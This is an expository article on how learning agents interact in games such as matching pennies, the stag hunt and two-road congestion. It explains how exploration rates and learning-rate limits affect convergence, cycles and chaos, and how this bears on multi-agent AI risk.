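# Limiting how learning agents interact, and what it does to stability, coordination and useful autonomy

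## Learning agents, and what it means for a group of them to be stable

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, called agents, that act in the same environment, each pursuing its own goal. Examples include trading algorithms on a stock exchange, robots in a warehouse, and the pricing software of competing shops. A learning agent changes how it chooses based on results, repeating actions more often if they worked well and less often if they did badly. When several agents learn at once, their joint behaviour changes over time in a way that nobody programmed into any one of them. Researchers call this process the learning dynamics. The joint behaviour may become steady, cycle forever, or keep changing in a way that no one can forecast far ahead.

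Designers and regulators can influence the path by constraining how the agents interact. They can slow the agents down, restrict whom each agent meets, forbid certain actions, or control which messages pass between them. Any such constraint is an interaction rule, or limit. Whether a limit helps depends on what people want from the group. They usually want it to be "stable", but the word has several meanings, and a group can be stable in one sense but not another even when it has only two players with two choices each.

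### One learner and several

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical reward. Q-learning, one of its best-known algorithms, keeps a running estimate $Q(a)$ of how much each action $a$ is worth. After the agent takes an action and receives a reward $r$, it moves the estimate part of the way towards that reward:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \varepsilon\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

The number $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate: how far the learner moves after each round. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an old estimate of 5 and a reward of 7 give a new estimate of 5.2. (Where actions also change the situation the agent faces next, the target includes the estimated value of what follows.)

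The agent then uses its estimates to choose actions. Always taking the action with the highest estimate is risky, because the agent learns nothing about actions it never tries. In one common method, the agent chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/T}$, where $Q(a)$ is its estimate for that action and $T$ is the exploration rate. At high $T$ the choices are close to random, and as $T$ approaches zero the agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimate.

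When a single agent learns in a fixed environment, its estimates can be proven to converge to the true values, because those values don't change. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, a survey by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), gives two conditions for this: the agent must try every action often enough in every situation, and its learning rate must shrink towards zero.

The guarantees for a single learner no longer hold when a second learner is added. The single-agent proof assumes that rewards depend only on the current situation and the agent's own action. With two learners, the value of one agent's action also depends on how often the other agent takes each of its own actions, and the other agent keeps changing that in response to the first. Bloembergen and colleagues describe the learner as pursuing a moving target. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration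 stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, likewise warn that single-agent guarantees do not generally carry over, and that training may oscillate or even collapse. Still, Bloembergen and colleagues note that agents that ignore one another's learning have performed well in many settings, though without a guarantee.

### Two small games

This is simplest to see in game theory. A game specifies the players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy is the set of probabilities with which a player picks its actions, so "always heads" and "heads 70% of the time" are both strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

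In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| First player: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The players' interests are exactly opposed, so the game is zero-sum. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Against an opponent who does this, heads and tails both earn zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

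Choosing a side of the road is the opposite case. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses it to illustrate the simplest coordination game, in which both players get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of convention on coordination games.

| | Second driver: left | Second driver: right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver: left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
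| First driver: right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two drivers approach each other, there are three equilibria. Both can keep left, both can keep right, or each can flip a coin, in which case they pass safely half the time. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and everyone follows it because the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of American drivers keeping right, and contrasts it with eating and sleeping, which are just as regular but are not conventions because nobody chose them.

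### What a pair of learners does over time

Even when a game has an equilibrium, learners still have to reach it. A standard model of how their behavior changes is the replicator dynamics, which biologists devised for competing types in a population. In this model, the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's current average. In their survey, Bloembergen and colleagues recount a 1997 proof by Börgers and Sarin that one of the most basic reinforcement learners follows exactly these dynamics when its steps become very small. In the survey's simulations, learners taking very small steps followed the predicted curves.

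On the road, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the first and the second driver keep left. The equations become

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

where the dot means rate of change. If both start at 0.6, keeping left pays each of them slightly more than keeping right, so both probabilities rise, which makes keeping left pay better still. They end at 1. Whenever $x$ and $y$ add up to more than 1 the pair finishes on the left, and whenever they add up to less it finishes on the right. Either convention is a rest point, a combination at which learning changes nothing further, and after a small disturbance the drivers return to it. The coin-flipping equilibrium is a rest point too, but almost any nudge sends the drivers away from it for good.

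Now let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of heads in matching pennies:

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \dot{y} = -y(1-y)(4x-2)$$

Suppose the first player starts at 0.8 and the second at 0.5. The second player wants a mismatch and does better with tails, so $y$ falls. Once the second player is showing mostly tails, the first does better by matching, so $x$ falls too. When $x$ drops below one half, the second player does better with heads, so $y$ rises again, and $x$ later rises with it. The pair returns to where it began and repeats the same path without settling, which is called a cycle. The product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant throughout. Here it equals 0.04, so each player's probability of heads swings between 0.2 and 0.8.

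A third possibility is chaos, in which behaviour follows fixed rules but nobody can predict it far ahead, because tiny differences at the start grow. Geng and colleagues found it in a version of matching pennies with two states, where the players' actions can affect which state comes next. When the agents cared little about future rewards, their strategies moved in closed loops. As the agents cared more, the motion became quasi-periodic, coming close to repeating but never doing so exactly, and then chaotic. The equations contain no random shocks, so the unpredictability comes entirely from two agents adapting to each other. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an earlier study of pairs of learners, attributes both chaos and cycles to agents being self-interested and short-sighted.

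Finally, a group may change its behaviour abruptly after a small change in its circumstances. In the road game, where learning comes to rest depends on the exploration rate $T$ from the recipe above, which is the same for both drivers. At $T = 0.4$ there are two imperfect conventions, in which each driver keeps to the agreed side roughly 85% of the time. At $T = 0.6$ neither exists, and the only rest point left is the coin flip. The conventions disappear at exactly $T = 0.5$, so two drivers with a working convention can lose it to a slight increase in randomness, even though the road and the payoffs are unchanged. Geng and colleagues credit Leonardos and Piliouras with showing that exploration can have this kind of effect in a broader model of Q-learning.

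### Three senses of "stable"

In the strictest sense, a group of learning agents is stable if its play in each round settles, meaning that the agents' strategies approach a rest point, stay there, and return after a small disturbance. Drivers who learn to keep left are stable in this way, but players of matching pennies are not.

In a weaker sense, a group is stable if its long-run average play settles. In the matching-pennies cycle, each player shows heads half the time on average, which is the equilibrium, even though neither player is ever there for more than a moment. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that average play converges to equilibrium for a family of learning rules in every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. According to *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*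 (2023), economists, game theorists and optimisation theorists long concentrated on such averages, and interest in day-to-day play came later.

The remaining sense is that play stays inside a known region, such as the range from 0.2 to 0.8. We can't work out the players' exact strategies at a given moment from that range alone, but we can rule out a player who shows heads 95% of the time. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a related result for a wide class of learners in zero-sum games, including networks of them. They showed that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) treats this recurrence as a kind of predictability, since behaviour approximately repeats itself. That seems a little generous,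 because the theorem puts no limit on how long a repeat may take.

Geng and colleagues explain why play cannot simply spiral in to the equilibrium. They prove that when agents do not explore, a set of starting strategies may stretch and fold as the agents learn, but its volume, suitably weighted, stays the same. If an equilibrium attracted every strategy near it, the volume of a small set around it would shrink to zero. So no equilibrium in which every player mixes over all its actions can attract all the strategies near it.

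The differences between the three senses matter in practice. Multiplicative weights is a popular learning rule that scales each action's weight up or down according to its results. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) describes Bailey and Piliouras's finding that when two such learners play a zero-sum game, the average of their strategies converges to equilibrium, but the strategies themselves drift towards the edge, where a player hardly uses some actions. Someone who monitored only the average would miss this drift. That would be a serious problem in an electricity grid, which can fail at peak load even if its average load over the year is safe.

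Agents' strategies, averaged over time, may also fail to reach an equilibrium that stays fixed. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even in very simple games whose payoffs vary on a schedule, as demand does between day and night.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows that in some games no possible learning dynamics, whether in continuous time or in steps, converges to the Nash equilibria or even to approximate ones. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that this result relies on a strict definition of convergence and on one special game with three actions per player, and it uses complexity theory to try to cover more ordinary games and looser definitions. Even so, designers should not expect an interaction rule to make play settle at equilibrium in every game, and they have to specify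 which game and which kind of stability they mean.

### Stable, coordinated and good

An outcome can be stable in even the strictest sense without being desirable. A group is predictable if an observer can tell in advance what it will do, and coordinated if the agents' actions fit together. Whether the outcome is good depends on the payoffs to the agents and to everyone else they affect.

The stag hunt shows how these differ. In the version Bloembergen and colleagues use, two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 1. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability $p$, choosing stag yields $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$ on average, which exceeds 3 only when $p$ is above two thirds. Two learners who start out choosing at random will therefore drift towards hare and settle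 there. Their play is then perfectly predictable, and neither is left hunting stag alone. But each gets 3 when both could get 4, and a rule that only held their behaviour steady would keep them at the lower payoff.

Matching pennies is the reverse case. The players never settle, yet in the long run each earns an average of zero, the same as at equilibrium. Their cycling could still matter a good deal to someone who had to plan around it.

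Payoffs to those outside the group also matter. Collusion is coordination among agents that harms outsiders, for instance by keeping prices high. A group that colludes may be stable and well rewarded at its customers' expense.

### Why the question comes up for AI

Much of this theory predates current AI systems, and its relevance to them depends on how much AI agents adapt to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that advanced agents will increasingly do so. It distinguishes three ways a group can fail: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where people wanted competition. It also identifies seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. One is destabilising dynamics, which covers feedback loops, cycles, chaos,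 abrupt shifts (called phase transitions) and the trouble an agent has when other agents adapt in ways that expose it to conditions it never trained on.

In their account, cycles are harmless in themselves but can undermine a design that assumes equilibrium. They cite work by Paes Leme and colleagues on automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. This format is designed to make honest bidding each bidder's best policy. When learning programs did the bidding, their bids could fail to converge to what the items were worth to them, so the auction no longer secured honest bidding. Speed makes the problem worse because people may have no time to step in, as in the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

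Agents can affect each other's behaviour without retraining. A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, usually with tools and a message channel. It may keep the same weights throughout a task and still respond to every message it receives. Hammond and colleagues mention a small demonstration by Fort, who connected GPT-4(V), an older model that interprets images, in a loop with DALL-E 3, an image generator. Neither model was learning, but the outputs were either stable or unstable depending on the initial input.

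Chaos appears in many mathematical models of learning, and more readily as the number of agents grows, but according to the paper there were no known cases in the frontier AI systems of early 2025. The paper also acknowledges that research had mostly examined small, abstract games with simple learners. Its proposals are therefore tentative and intended for safety-critical settings. Regulators could require agents to pause their interactions, or return to earlier strategies, once behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, regulators might control whether models update at the same time, cap the size and frequency of learning updates, or restrict how many agents interact, either by technical means or by charging for access, as cities charge for congested roads.

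In May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting international consensus includes multi-agent stability among its ten principles for managing AI agents. "Stability" there means resilience to failures that arise between agents, such as feedback loops and cascading errors. This is broader than any of the mathematical senses, and a system could satisfy it without ever settling. Under the guidance, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share context, and organisations that deploy agents should test them together, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation. Multi-agent stability is among the newest of the principles, as the guidance acknowledges.

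Limits can act on different parts of an interaction. Keeping an agent's exploration rate high makes it react less sharply to a small advantage, while a limit on its learning rate controls how fast its behaviour changes. Limits on contacts determine who affects whom, which researchers study with network games, where each agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours. Limits on actions include social laws, which are rules fixed in advance that forbid all agents certain actions in certain situations. Timing rules make agents wait, take turns or stop, and communication rules govern what they may tell one another and when. The tightest limit is assigned work, where someone decides beforehand which agent does what. This spares the agents from having to coordinate, but it also stops them from discovering a better division of the work.

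## Limits on how sharply agents respond, in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors

Players in matching pennies cycle without settling because each reacts to the other's slightest bias. Designers can weaken this reaction by keeping the exploration rate $T$ above some minimum. In an idealised version of the game, any amount of exploration ends the cycle. Other games may need much more, and in some, exploration leaves the agents worse off.

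### Q-learning as an equation

The replicator dynamics describe learners that don't explore. To include exploration, suppose that an agent updates its estimates by Q-learning, chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, and takes very small steps. Its probability $x_i$ of choosing action $i$ then follows

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\Big[\,r_i-\bar r \;-\; T\Big(\ln x_i-\sum_j x_j\ln x_j\Big)\Big]$$

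Here $r_i$ is the average payoff of action $i$ against the other agents' current strategies, and $\bar r$ is the agent's average payoff over all its actions. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, call these equations the Q-learning dynamics. One round of learning corresponds to $\varepsilon/T$ units of time in these equations, where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate.

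The part without $T$ is the replicator rule, which is all that remains at $T=0$. The part with $T$ pulls the agent towards choosing all its actions equally often. If the agent rarely picks an action, $\ln x_i$ lies far below its average and this part raises the action's probability, while it lowers the probability of actions the agent picks often.

The agent comes to rest where the two parts balance, which happens when

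$$x_i=\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

for every action. When all agents satisfy this condition at once, they are at a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players of limited rationality. Each agent responds to what the others really do, but imperfectly: it picks better actions more often without always picking the best.

### Matching pennies with exploration

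The effect of $T$ is easiest to see in log-odds. Let $u=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, where $x$ is the first player's probability of heads, and define $v$ in the same way from the second player's probability $y$. An even mix gives $u=0$, and a probability of 0.8 gives $u\approx1.39$. With payoffs of plus and minus 1, the Q-learning dynamics become

$$\dot u=(4y-2)-Tu,\qquad \dot v=-(4x-2)-Tv$$

Close to the even mix, $4y-2$ is almost the same as $v$. At $y=0.55$, for instance, the first is 0.2 and the second 0.2007. Replacing one by the other, and doing the same for $x$ and $u$, leaves

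$$\dot u=v-Tu,\qquad \dot v=-u-Tv$$

The squared distance from the even mix, $u^2+v^2$, then changes at the rate $-2T(u^2+v^2)$. With $T=0$, the distance stays constant and play circles forever. With positive $T$, the distance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-Tt}$. One full turn takes $2\pi$ units of time, so each turn multiplies the distance by $e^{-2\pi T}$. At $T=0.1$, the distance shrinks by about 47% per turn, and about 4% of it remains after five turns. At $T=0.01$, it shrinks by about 6% per turn.

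These percentages hold for small disturbances in continuous time. Larger disturbances, such as a player starting at 0.8, also die out, but at a different rate. The product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, which stayed constant in the cycle without exploration, now grows, because its logarithm changes at the rate $T[(2x-1)u+(2y-1)v]$. This rate is positive everywhere except at the even mix, where the product is at its maximum, so play spirals in to that point.

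The assumption of continuous time is the more serious restriction. Real learners move in steps, and each step carries them slightly outside the curve they are following, so exploration can steady the players only if they also learn slowly enough. If both players update on expected payoffs with $T=0.1$, they spiral inwards only when the learning rate is below about 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.1, a small disturbance grows.

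### Chaos with three actions, and with fifty

These equations can't produce chaos when two players have two actions each. Two numbers describe the players' joint behaviour, so its path lies in a plane, where a smooth path can't cross itself. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* explains that, by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, such a system can do little other than settle or cycle. A third action makes more complicated behaviour possible.

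Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the score for a tie can vary. Their equations are the replicator dynamics, so $T=0$. When ties scored 0, the players' strategies moved in regular loops that came close to repeating. When ties favoured one player at the other's expense, which kept the game zero-sum, some starting points still led to regular motion but others led to chaos. The paper reports how fast small differences grow for five starting points. Three of these were chaotic when a tie was worth 0.25 to one player, and four were when it was worth 0.5. In the most chaotic case at 0.25, a tiny difference between two starting points doubled roughly every 14 units of time, or a little over two turns of the matching-pennies cycle.

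Chaotic and regular paths lay so close together that Sato and colleagues could not tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point would produce. Every path earned the same average payoff in the long run as the equilibrium, but chaos made payoffs vary more from round to round, so the researchers suggest that a cautious player would prefer the equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested how common such behaviour is in randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. Their learners also forget old payoffs and choose with some randomness. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how fast they forget, and $\beta$ sets how strongly they favour moves that have done well. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ has the same role as $T$, because fast forgetting and weak preferences both keep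 a learner's choices close to random.

Whether play settled depended on that ratio and on how strongly the players' interests conflicted. Strategies tended to converge when the game was nearly zero-sum and memory was short. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memory was long, strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. The most complicated chaos appeared in games with moderately opposed payoffs, and Galla and Farmer say they don't understand why. In those runs, a player could be almost certain to choose a move for a while and later choose it with a probability as low as $10^{-72}$. The players' combined payoff also alternated between quiet stretches and bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

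Galla and Farmer calculated where stable play ends in the limit of infinitely many moves and very small steps. For a given degree of conflict, the boundary depends only on $\alpha/\beta$. A designer could therefore estimate how much exploration a large game needs to stay stable, at least if it resembles a typical random one. In the human experiments they used for comparison, people's measured learning parameters fell near or inside the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used games with few moves. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found complex behaviour even more likely with more than two players, so the amount of exploration that stabilises a two-player game may not be enough for a larger group.

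### Games where exploration guarantees that play settles

A much stronger result holds for games of pure competition. Leonardos and colleagues consider a network of any number of agents, where each agent plays a two-player game with every neighbour and must use the same strategy against all of them. They assume that the agents' payoffs, each multiplied by some fixed positive weight, always add up to zero. Matching pennies and the zero-sum versions of rock-paper-scissors qualify. If every agent has a positive exploration rate, however small, the Q-learning dynamics have exactly one quantal response equilibrium, even if the rates differ between agents. Play approaches this equilibrium exponentially fast from any start in which every action has positive probability.

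The proof tracks the distance between current play $\mathbf x$ and the rest point $\mathbf p$. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard gauge of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The rate of change of the weighted total has two parts, one from the payoffs and one from exploration. Because the game is zero-sum, the agents' payoff parts cancel exactly, which leaves

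$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_k w_k D(\mathbf p_k\,\|\,\mathbf x_k)=-\sum_k w_kT_k\big[D(\mathbf p_k\,\|\,\mathbf x_k)+D(\mathbf x_k\,\|\,\mathbf p_k)\big]$$

where $w_k$ is agent $k$'s weight and $T_k$ its exploration rate. The right-hand side is negative until play reaches the rest point. Competition on its own neither brings the agents closer to rest nor drives them away, so even slight exploration decides the matter. Near the even mix in matching pennies, this formula gives back the 47% per turn.

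The condition that every agent explores can matter. In simulations of a lopsided matching pennies game with two agents, Leonardos and colleagues found that exploration by one of them was enough. They then linked seven agents in a chain, rewarding each for matching the next agent and differing from the previous one, and ran the game 100 times. When only the first three explored, the fourth and sixth agents still ended up in different places from run to run. When all seven explored, every run finished in the same place. A rule requiring only some agents in a network to explore could therefore leave others unpredictable.

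The convergence guarantee holds only in zero-sum games. *Coupled Replicator Equations* reports that agents whose memories fade can still cycle or become chaotic, so this must happen in games whose payoffs are not strictly opposed.

Exploration can also take the form of mutation, which biologists add to the replicator dynamics so that a little probability constantly moves from each action to the others. In the simplest version, mutation at rate $M$ has the same effect near the even mix of matching pennies as exploration at $T=M$. For rock-paper-scissors, *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2023) finds that mutation can lead learners to the equilibrium in some cases where they would otherwise move away from it, sometimes chaotically. Bauer, Alonso and colleagues (2024) turn the idea into a learning algorithm in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*. They kept one variant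 simple so that they could prove when it converges, by relating it to the replicator equations with mutation. In experiments, their variants converged in some larger games where two more complicated, established algorithms, WoLF-PHC and a modified form of Q-learning, did not. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) shows that mutation can create attracting rest points very close to an equilibrium, but not in every game. Which games have such points remains an open problem.

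### Whether a cleverer learning rule would do instead

All the learners so far respond to current payoffs without predicting the other player's next move. An opponent who noticed the matching-pennies cycle could predict the next move and profit from it, and Sato and colleagues take this as a sign that regular cycles won't persist between capable players. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either converge to equilibrium or become chaotic, since in both cases neither player has anything left to exploit. If sophisticated learners reliably converged, designers would not need to limit how sharply they respond, and two theorems bear on whether they do converge.

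The earlier result, from Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 paper *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, concerns what the agents know. A learning rule is "uncoupled" if the way a player adjusts doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on their actions. Q-learning and the replicator dynamics both fit this description, as would most software that competing firms deploy against one another. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. A rule may still work well in a narrower class of games. Two-player zero-sum games are an obvious candidate, because a player who knows its own payoffs there also knows its opponent's.

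Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on knowledge. Their agents may know every payoff in the game and may follow any rule under which current strategies fully determine what happens next, with small differences in strategy leading to small differences shortly afterwards. The theorem has two further assumptions:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, so that agents who reach one stay there.
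- Convergence means that some measure of distance from equilibrium falls continually along every path until play reaches an equilibrium, and takes the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

Under these assumptions, there is a two-player game with three actions per player in which no rule converges. Its equilibria form a closed loop, and the proof depends on that shape. If every path ran downhill to the loop, learning would gradually squeeze the space of all possible strategies into a thin ring around it. This is impossible because the space has no hole, a ring does, and continuous motion can't create one.

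The loop exists only because several payoffs in the game are tied, and almost all games lack such ties. For any game without them, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges, in which the agents pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. But the agents must compute the equilibrium first, and no known algorithm can do that efficiently in large games. The researchers also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria. This version holds for a range of games around the original one, so it doesn't depend on exact ties, but it needs the stronger assumption that agents stop moving as soon as they reach any approximate equilibrium.

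*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* adds a second, more elaborate family of convergent rules for games without ties. It proves that even one step of the rules in either family is too hard to compute, given standard assumptions in computer science. It conjectures that every rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium in all games is also too hard to compute. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the paper gives reasons to think that the usual methods of proof will fail.

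Neither theorem covers agents that choose their next strategy at random. Milionis and colleagues point out that players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the game. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can use that memory to find an equilibrium in fixed actions with certainty whenever one exists, but matching pennies has none.

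A cleverer learning rule may therefore make limits unnecessary in a particular game whose structure the designer knows, but probably not in general. The theorem of Milionis and colleagues doesn't apply to exploring agents, because its first assumption is that agents stay at a Nash equilibrium once they reach one. Exploring agents do so only where the equilibrium is also a rest point of their own learning rule. They settle, but usually at a point from which each could still gain a little by changing its strategy.

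### What exploration costs

In ordinary matching pennies this makes no difference, because the equilibrium is already an even mix. Leonardos and colleagues use a lopsided version in which the second player's stakes are twice the first's:

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 2, −4 | −2, 4 |
| First player: tails | 0, 0 | 2, −4 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the first player shows heads a third of the time and the second player two thirds. If both explore at $T=0.1$, the second player's share of heads settles at about 65%. At $T=1$, it settles at 54% and the first player's at 32%. A forecast based on the Nash equilibrium would be noticeably wrong, though the players would hardly notice the difference, since the second player's average loss rises only from 1.33 to 1.35.

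Leonardos and colleagues suggest recovering the equilibrium by starting the agents with high exploration and lowering it slowly enough for learning to keep up. Play then follows the moving rest point to a Nash equilibrium. The process has to be slow because the pull towards the rest point weakens as exploration falls. This is reasonable for competitive games, but it can do lasting harm when the agents would gain by working together.

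Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, demonstrate the harm in a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs from the one described earlier:

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First hunter: hare | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Suppose that both hunters have learned to hunt stag and earn 3 each. As their exploration rates slowly rise together, the probability that each chooses stag at first falls gradually from nearly 100% to 82%. At $T\approx0.36$ the cooperative rest point vanishes, and play moves to the only remaining rest point, where each hunter chooses stag about 2% of the time. When exploration later returns to zero, the hunters still hunt hare and earn 1.5 each.

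The drivers choosing a side of the road could lose their convention in the same way, but they would find an equally good one once exploration fell again. The hunters end up worse off because hare is the safer choice. Against a partner who picks at random, hare earns 1.75 on average and stag earns 1.5. Game theorists call an equilibrium with this kind of advantage risk-dominant. Leonardos and Piliouras show that when both agents prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration by even one of them leads both to the risk-dominant one, wherever they began.

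In other games the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one, and a burst of exploration moves agents out of a poor convention. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any factor, however large, a period of exploration multiplies every agent's eventual payoff by at least that factor in some games and divides it by at least that factor in others. If the agents prefer different equilibria, the result depends on when each one explores and how intensely. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* finds cases in which a self-interested player does best by responding imprecisely to payoffs, because this steers the pair to the equilibrium that the player prefers.

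All these games are stable in the strict sense that learning settles at an equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that Q-learning always converges to quantal response equilibria in potential games, where a single shared function tracks every agent's incentive to change its action. The stag hunt is a potential game, and the hunters' choices were steady both before and after the collapse. A regulator who required more exploration to keep a group steady would need to know which equilibrium the group was in and how close it was to the threshold, because easing the requirement afterwards wouldn't undo the damage.

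## Limits on how fast agents change, with drivers choosing between two roads

In matching pennies, exploration steadied the players only if they also learned slowly. How tightly the learning rate $\varepsilon$ must be capped depends on the size of the group. Commuters choosing between two roads show why. This is a congestion game, in which an option gets worse as more people choose it. Drivers who adjust in small enough steps settle into the split that suits everyone best, but with larger steps they can keep shifting the traffic jam from one road to the other.

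### The multiplicative-weights rule

Suppose each driver gives each road a weight and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. After each day's drive, the driver learns both travel times and applies the multiplicative-weights rule, which multiplies each road's weight by $e^{-\varepsilon c}$, where $c$ is that road's travel time. The slower road loses a larger share of its weight, and a higher $\varepsilon$ makes both losses larger.

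Let there be $N$ thousand drivers, all using the same rule with the same starting weights, and let each road take one minute for every thousand cars on it. If $x$ is the share of drivers on road one, that road takes $Nx$ minutes and road two takes $N(1-x)$. The difference is $N(2x-1)$, so the log-odds of choosing road one change overnight as follows:

$$\ln\frac{x_{\text{new}}}{1-x_{\text{new}}}=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}-\varepsilon N(2x-1)$$

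At the equilibrium, half the drivers take each road. Now let the share on road one be slightly above a half, at $\tfrac12+d$. The log-odds are then about $4d$, and the rule lowers them by $2\varepsilon Nd$. Dividing by 4 gives the next day's deviation:

$$d_{\text{new}}\approx\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon N}{2}\right)d$$

If $\varepsilon N$ is below 2, the deviation shrinks without changing sign. If it is between 2 and 4, the drivers overshoot by less each day. If it is above 4, they overshoot by more each day. The table shows the share of drivers on road one for towns of two sizes, both with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

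| Day | $N=30$ | $N=60$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 48% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 69% |
| 3 | 49% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 50% | 7% |
| 6 | 50% | 93% |

Traffic in the smaller town settles within a week. In the larger one, the share of drivers on one road ends up alternating between about 93% and 7%. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved that the same threshold applies to large disturbances. When $\varepsilon N$ is at most 4, traffic settles as long as both roads have some drivers at the start. Above 4, almost every starting split leads to a two-day cycle.

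A learning rate that is safe for a small group can therefore fail in a larger one. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the roads can handle up to 40,000 drivers, a limit that Chotibut and colleagues call the system's carrying capacity. If traffic doubles, the highest safe learning rate halves. A town that tested a route-planning app on 30,000 drivers would find no problem, but the same app would cause daily jams with 60,000. A regulator can't set a sensible limit on agents' learning rates without knowing or limiting how many of them will respond to the same signal.

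### Good averages and bad days

Over any two days of the cycle, each road carries half the traffic on average and takes 30 minutes on average, exactly as at equilibrium. But on each single day, 93% of the drivers take 56 minutes while the rest take 4. The average time per driver is

$$N\left[x^2+(1-x)^2\right]$$

which comes to about 52 minutes, against 30 for an even split. Someone who ignored the news and took the same road every day would average 30. The other drivers lose 22 minutes a trip by chasing whichever road was quicker yesterday.

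The log-odds on any day equal their starting value minus $\varepsilon N$ times the sum of all past values of $2x-1$. Chotibut and colleagues show that the log-odds stay bounded, so the sum does too. Dividing that sum by the number of days gives the average of $2x-1$, which therefore tends to zero. The average of $x$ then tends to $1/2$, whether or not $x$ itself does.

Economists often judge such systems by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total. Here it equals 1, so selfish drivers at equilibrium achieve the lowest possible total cost. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the actual average cost can nevertheless come arbitrarily close to the worst possible, which is twice the best. Like the stag hunters who settle on hare, these drivers are predictable but badly off. As $N$ grows with $\varepsilon$ fixed, nearly all of them take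 one road and then nearly all move to the other.

One standard remedy is to shrink the learning rate over time, for example to $1/\sqrt n$ on day $n$. With $N=60$, the rate drops below the threshold after 225 days. With ten times the traffic, this takes 22,500 days, or about 62 years, because the wait grows with the square of $N$. Chotibut and colleagues add that if traffic grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt n$, with a large enough constant of proportionality, the rate never drops below the threshold.

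### Chaos on unequal roads

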